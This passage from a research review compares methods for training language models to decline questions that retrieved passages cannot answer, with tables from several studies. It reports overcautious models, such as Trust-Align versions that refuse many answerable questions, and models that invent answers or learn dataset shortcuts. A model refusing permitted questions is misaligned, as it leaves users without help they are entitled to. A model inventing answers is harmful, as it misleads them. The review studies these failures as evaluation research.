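| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.5% → 70.2% | 32.0% → 14.4% | 22.7% → 17.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.1% → 69.4% | 18.6% → 17.6% | 27.3% → 9.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5% → 61.4% | 10.8% → 19.0% | 48.2% → 20.3% |

All four models answered more questions correctly and invented fewer answers, with the drop in invented answers ranging from moderate to large. Over-abstention also fell in two of the models, but the other two refused more often, by three points for the larger model and eight for the smaller.

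Before training, Llama-3.1-8B was far from the best available trade-off between the two kinds of error. After training, none of the 39 untrained models matched it on both, averaged across the four sets. This advantage comes from the two sources it trained on. On the other two sets, which Zhang and colleagues kept for testing, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning makes fewer errors of both kinds. Training still greatly reduced Llama's over-answering there, from 45.9% to 11.0% on the true passages and from 47.0% to 12.3% on the counterfactual ones.

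### Learning to recognise the dataset

Matched pairs take work to build. A cheaper way is to take answerable questions from one collection and unanswerable ones from another, and Zhang and colleagues tried this in both directions. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training examples | Multi-hop: over-answering | Multi-hop: over-abstention | Single-hop: over-answering | Single-hop: over-abstention |
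|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Answerable multi-hop, unanswerable single-hop | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Answerable single-hop, unanswerable multi-hop | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Matched pairs from both | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

When the answerable and unanswerable training questions came from different collections, the model mostly learned to answer one collection and abstain on the other. The collections are easy to tell apart because a multi-hop question comes with several passages and a single-hop question with one. After training on answerable single-hop and unanswerable multi-hop questions, the model answered no multi-hop questions correctly. A test made up only of unanswerable multi-hop questions would have missed this failure, because the model correctly abstained on 96.7% of them.

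The damage varied between models. Qwen3-4B's strict accuracy on the multi-hop set rose from 32.9% to 45.5% and 47.3% under the two mismatched regimes, and to 60.5% with matched pairs.

A model trained on BeInfo's randomly chosen distractors may learn a similar shortcut, asking for clarification whenever no passage shares the question's topic, without checking whether a passage on the right topic contains the answer. This is an inference, since no published experiment tests BeInfo's models on near-misses like those in PFaithBench. If it is right, a BeInfo assistant asked the price of breakfast would ask for clarification when search returned only pages about the pool and the gym, but would invent a price when search returned a breakfast page that listed hours and no price.

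Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also warn in *GRACE* that missing evidence is trivial to spot when the passages in unanswerable examples have little to do with the question. They compared their own training data with a simpler version, in which answerable questions came with only the supporting passages and unanswerable ones with randomly chosen distractors. The simpler version lowered correct refusals from 66.2% to 59.8%, a difference of 13 out of 204 questions that could be due to chance. The overlap between the model's quoted evidence and the reference fell much more, from 70 to 45.

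### How many unanswerable questions to include

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of answerable examples in the training data. Averaged over the four test sets, Llama-3.1-8B's results were:

| Answerable share | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.7% | 8.7% | 33.4% |
| 0% | 5.1% | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 52.8% |
| 50% | 13.1% | 14.5% | 62.2% |
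| 75% | 37.4% | 5.8% | 48.8% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

These extremes follow from the reward. A model trained only on answerable questions is never rewarded for declining, and a model that can't judge whether a text contains the answer scores best by always choosing whichever response, answering or declining, was correct in most of its training examples. Many question-answering datasets contain only answerable questions, and training on such questions alone left this model worse at declining than it was before the training.

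Between the extremes, the share of answerable examples gives some control over the balance between refusals and inventions. A hotel that minds refusals more could choose 75%, where both errors are lower than before training, while one that minds inventions more could choose 50%. At 25%, both errors are higher than at 50%, so that choice makes no sense for this model. The extra unanswerable examples reduced correct answers without reducing inventions.

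A reward that penalises wrong answers as heavily as refusals produced a similar pattern. About 91% of BeInfo's training data is answerable, but the best share for BeInfo may be different because it learns by imitating finished replies instead of from a reward.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their training doesn't affect general ability. The results for Llama-3.1-8B support this. Its score rose from 33.4% to 38.0% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 76.9% to 77.8% on a test of instruction-following. Qwen3-4B improved slightly on the same two tests but fell from 34.9% to 31.0% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and from 44.4% to 41.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. None of these benchmarks measures how well a model holds a conversation, and every refusal in PFaithBench is supposed to be the same three words.

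### Trust-Align and the Minecraft test

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, came to a less favourable conclusion about abstention training. They used 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft* to test three models that other researchers had trained to abstain. The search collection contains the game's wiki as of 31 March 2025. It has answers to 700 of the questions, and the other 300 concern features whose pages appeared later.

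One of these questions is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. Search returns pages about leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, which make it easy to guess. Gemma 4 31B responded that the context didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on, answered that copper horse armour isn't a recognised item and so provides 0 points (the real figure is 4). Thakur and colleagues call this a *premise denial* and don't count it as a correct abstention, because the model has no grounds for claiming the item doesn't exist.

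Every question also opens with a short scene, such as riding a horse towards a fence. This makes the test a little more like real messages, in which people mention irrelevant details. Removing the scenes raised the average rate of correct abstention across ten models from 50.9% to 57.4%.

Two of the specially trained models use Trust-Align, a form of preference training that Maojia Song and colleagues published in 2025. It teaches a model to answer only from retrieved documents and to abstain otherwise. Thakur and colleagues compared each with the Qwen2.5 model it started from. For accuracy, a refusal counts as zero and a partly correct answer as half.

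| Model | Correct abstentions | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the published accuracies. On this test, the training increased the 3B model's correct refusals by 161 and reduced its correct answers by the equivalent of 185. For the 7B model, the figures were 98 and 234.

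A cautious model does less harm if it declines the questions it would have got wrong. Trust-Align made the 3B model only slightly more likely to decline those questions than ones it would have got right. The original model had scored 43.2% on the 395 answerable questions that the trained model declined, which implies a score of about 57% on the other 305. The training therefore removed many good answers along with the bad ones, as GopherCite's option to decline had.

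Thakur and colleagues describe the trained models as about as accurate as the originals on the questions they attempt, but they compare the trained models' accuracy on about 300 questions with the originals' on nearly all 700. On the same questions, the 3B model scored 52% after training and about 57% before, and the 7B model scored 57% after and about 65% before. The 3B model's smaller drop could be due to chance, but the training doesn't seem to have improved the answers the models still gave.

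Thakur and colleagues conclude from these results that abstention training moves models along the frontier rather than beyond it. They define the frontier as the highest rate of correct abstention that any of 40 other set-ups reaches while attempting at least a given share of answerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning off, has a correct abstention rate of 87.7% and attempts 78.7% of answerable questions. Trust-Align's abstention rate of 89.3% is higher, but within the margin of error, and the model attempts far fewer answerable questions.

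Training moved the 3B model from well inside the frontier between answering and abstaining to its far end, where few people would want to use it. Gemma 3 27B attempted 98.4% of answerable questions and abstained correctly on 71.3% of unanswerable ones, twice the 3B model's rate before training. Gemma 4 31B, which had no such training, would be a better choice for this task. It abstained correctly on 83.3% of unanswerable questions while attempting 95.7% of answerable ones.

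The third model, Abstain-R1 3B, also started from Qwen2.5-3B. Its developers used reinforcement learning to teach it to answer "I don't know" and say what information is missing. It abstained correctly on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the others, but most of the change came from its prompt. With the same prompt and no training, Qwen2.5-3B abstained correctly on 75.7% and attempted 75.9%. The training raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts by about 3, a much better tradeoff than Trust-Align's.

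### Text only, or text and memory

Trust-Align trains models to decline whenever the retrieved documents lack the answer, but the Minecraft test also accepts answers from memory. Some of the models' refusals may therefore have been correct under that rule.

In a side experiment, Thakur and colleagues gave nine untrained set-ups a single retrieved passage per question and told them to answer only from it. The set-ups declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. Only 46% of the answerable questions came with the right passage, so many of these refusals followed the instruction correctly.

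In the main test, though, the models got five passages, and the right one was among them for 91% of the answerable questions. It was missing for only about 63 questions, which can explain at most that many of the 3B model's 395 refusals. A strict model might also refuse when a passage supports the answer only with some background knowledge, but that would have to happen very often to account for the rest.

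Zhao and colleagues also tested Trust-Align under the rule it was designed for, which counts a question as answerable only if search found the supporting passages. The results were hardly better. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia, the published 3B version answered 44.6% of the answerable questions correctly and the 7B version 24.3%. When Zhao and colleagues applied Trust-Align's training to Qwen3-4B and gave it only the supporting passages, it answered 21.2% correctly, compared with 91.6% before that training. The reference answers are short, which may put Trust-Align's style at a disadvantage, but a language model graded the responses, and they didn't have to match the references word for word.

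### Rewarding answers and refusals together

*GRACE*, from January 2026, trains a model to show whether it has enough evidence to answer. If the model rates the evidence as sufficient, it quotes the supporting sentences and then answers. If not, it reports that the evidence is insufficient and may add a guess from memory, with a warning. For example, it might tell a hotel guest, "The hotel's information doesn't mention parking. Many hotels charge for it, but I can't confirm that here."

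To build the training data, Zhao and colleagues ran each question through several search programs of different quality. They made sure that half of the examples contained the supporting passages, and replaced those passages with distractors in the other half. Their reward has stages, and a model that fails one stage can't earn anything from the next:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the format is wrong,} \\ 0.5 & \text{if the format is right and the decision wrong,} \\ 1.5 & \text{if the model correctly declines,} \\ 1.5 + k & \text{if the model correctly decides to answer.} \end{cases}$$

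The bonus $k$ is a weighted sum of two overlaps, one between the quoted sentences and the reference evidence and one between the answer and the reference answer. The guess after a refusal receives no reward, so training does not encourage the model to rely on memory.

This reward favors answering. If $s$ is again the chance that the evidence is sufficient, answering has the higher expected reward when $s(1+k) > 1-s$, or $s > 1/(2+k)$. With a bonus of $k = 0.8$, the threshold is 36%, compared with 53% for the reward in PFaithBench.

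Zhao and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA and on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. The table gives the percentage of answerable questions that each model answered correctly and the percentage of unanswerable ones that it declined.

| Model and training | QASPER: answered | QASPER: declined | HotpotQA: answered | HotpotQA: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 78.8 | 42.2 | 89.5 | 60.8 |
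| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 62.3 | 67.3 | 84.1 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Trust-Align | 36.8 | 61.0 | 11.5 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3 | 74.9 | 91.6 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 70.6 | 30.7 | 27.4 | 89.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 62.8 | 63.0 | 87.5 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE | 70.1 | 74.5 | 88.9 | 44.6 |

On QASPER, GRACE raised Qwen's correct refusals by 33 points and lowered its correct answers by less than 5. It raised Llama's correct refusals by 44 points with almost no loss of correct answers. On HotpotQA, Qwen improved slightly on both measures, though it correctly refused only 11 more questions.

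Llama's result on HotpotQA is quite different. The untrained model refused far too often, and training reversed this. Its correct answers rose from 27.4% to 88.9%, but its correct refusals halved, from 89.2% to 44.6%. The reward favored answering, which may have contributed, although refusals still rose on QASPER. The untrained models also had a different prompt with three worked examples, one of which was a refusal, and that example may account for some of Llama's initial refusals.

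The models in the supervised rows learned to imitate finished replies made from the same data, with one fixed refusal for every unanswerable question. On QASPER, this lowered Qwen's correct answers by 17 points and raised its correct refusals by 25. On HotpotQA, both scores were lower than before training. Training with the reward on the same examples worked much better, which shows how much the training method matters. But Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences may not be repeatable.

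### A Greek model that still answers too much

Abstention was one of the main training goals in *GRACE*, but only a small part of *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026). That paper adapted Nemotron-3-Nano, an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, to answer questions in Greek from several passages and cite the one it used. A stronger model wrote 40,000 training examples, of which roughly a fifth were refusals. The passages in the refusal examples closely matched the question, which should make it harder for the model to decide whether to answer just by checking the topic. The training data also included about 207,000 general instruction conversations, so refusals made up less than 4% of the total.

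They tested the model on 4,946 questions about Greek Wikipedia articles, each with 8 to 40 passages. A quarter of the questions had no answer in the passages. Both versions of the model received the same instructions to cite and to abstain.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, among answers attempted | 29.4% | 66.9% |
| Faithful to the passages | 25.2% | 84.5% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 1.2% | 30.5% |
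| Answerable questions declined | 0.4% | 3.4% |

False abstentions rose eightfold, but only by three points, because they had been very rare. The model made about 361 more correct refusals and 112 more wrong ones. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 28.7% to 64.3%, even with every wrong refusal counted as a wrong answer. The model also became more faithful.

The fine-tuned model still answered about 70% of the unanswerable questions, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos advise anyone using it to treat abstention as unsolved. Its over-abstention rate is low partly because it rarely declines to answer at all. Part of the improvement probably comes from its better Greek, since the original model wasn't designed for Greek and used the passages badly.

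Outside the task, the training lowered the model's English scores. Its score on English MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.5% to 59.7%, and its score on a set of English science questions fell from 88.2% to 78.8%. The average across five English benchmarks fell by 3.3 points, while the average across eight Greek ones rose by 1.4. About 7% of the general conversations were in English to limit forgetting, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent it.

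### Why the studies disagree

Trust-Align lost more than half of its correct answers on the Minecraft questions, while training on matched pairs raised correct answers in all four models that Zhang and colleagues tried. The difference most likely comes from the training itself. Llama-3.1-8B's errors changed greatly with the share of answerable examples and the source of the unanswerable ones. A method that gets either wrong can produce a model that refuses nearly everything, while a good method can reduce both errors. The Minecraft study covers only two methods and three small models from a single family, too few to conclude that abstention training in general can't improve the trade-off between the two errors.

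Familiarity probably accounts for some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tested their models mostly on the kinds of questions used in training, while the Trust-Align models had no training on *Minecraft*. But Trust-Align also did badly on HotpotQA, and the Greek model improved on Wikipedia questions after training on legal, financial, medical and energy documents, so an unfamiliar subject doesn't always impair a model's judgement.

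The tests also rank models differently on how well they decline to answer, so a model's score on one is evidently a poor guide to its score on another. Qwen3-8B correctly declined 81.6% of PFaithBench's insufficient texts with reasoning off, but only 58.8% with it on. On the Minecraft questions, reasoning raised the same model's rate from 35.0% to 63.4%. The tests differ in whether they allow memory and in how they treat premise denials, and it isn't clear which difference explains the opposite results.

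All four studies also sort questions into answerable and unanswerable, but many real questions are partly answerable. If a guest asks when Sunday breakfast starts and whether there is a vegan menu, the best reply gives the time and says that the page doesn't mention a vegan menu. A model that has learned either to answer or to say "I don't know" may withhold the time or invent a menu.

A direct comparison would help settle the disagreement. Nobody has yet used the Minecraft questions to test a model trained on matched pairs, or trained Qwen2.5-3B with each method and measured the results under the same prompt and the same rule about memory.
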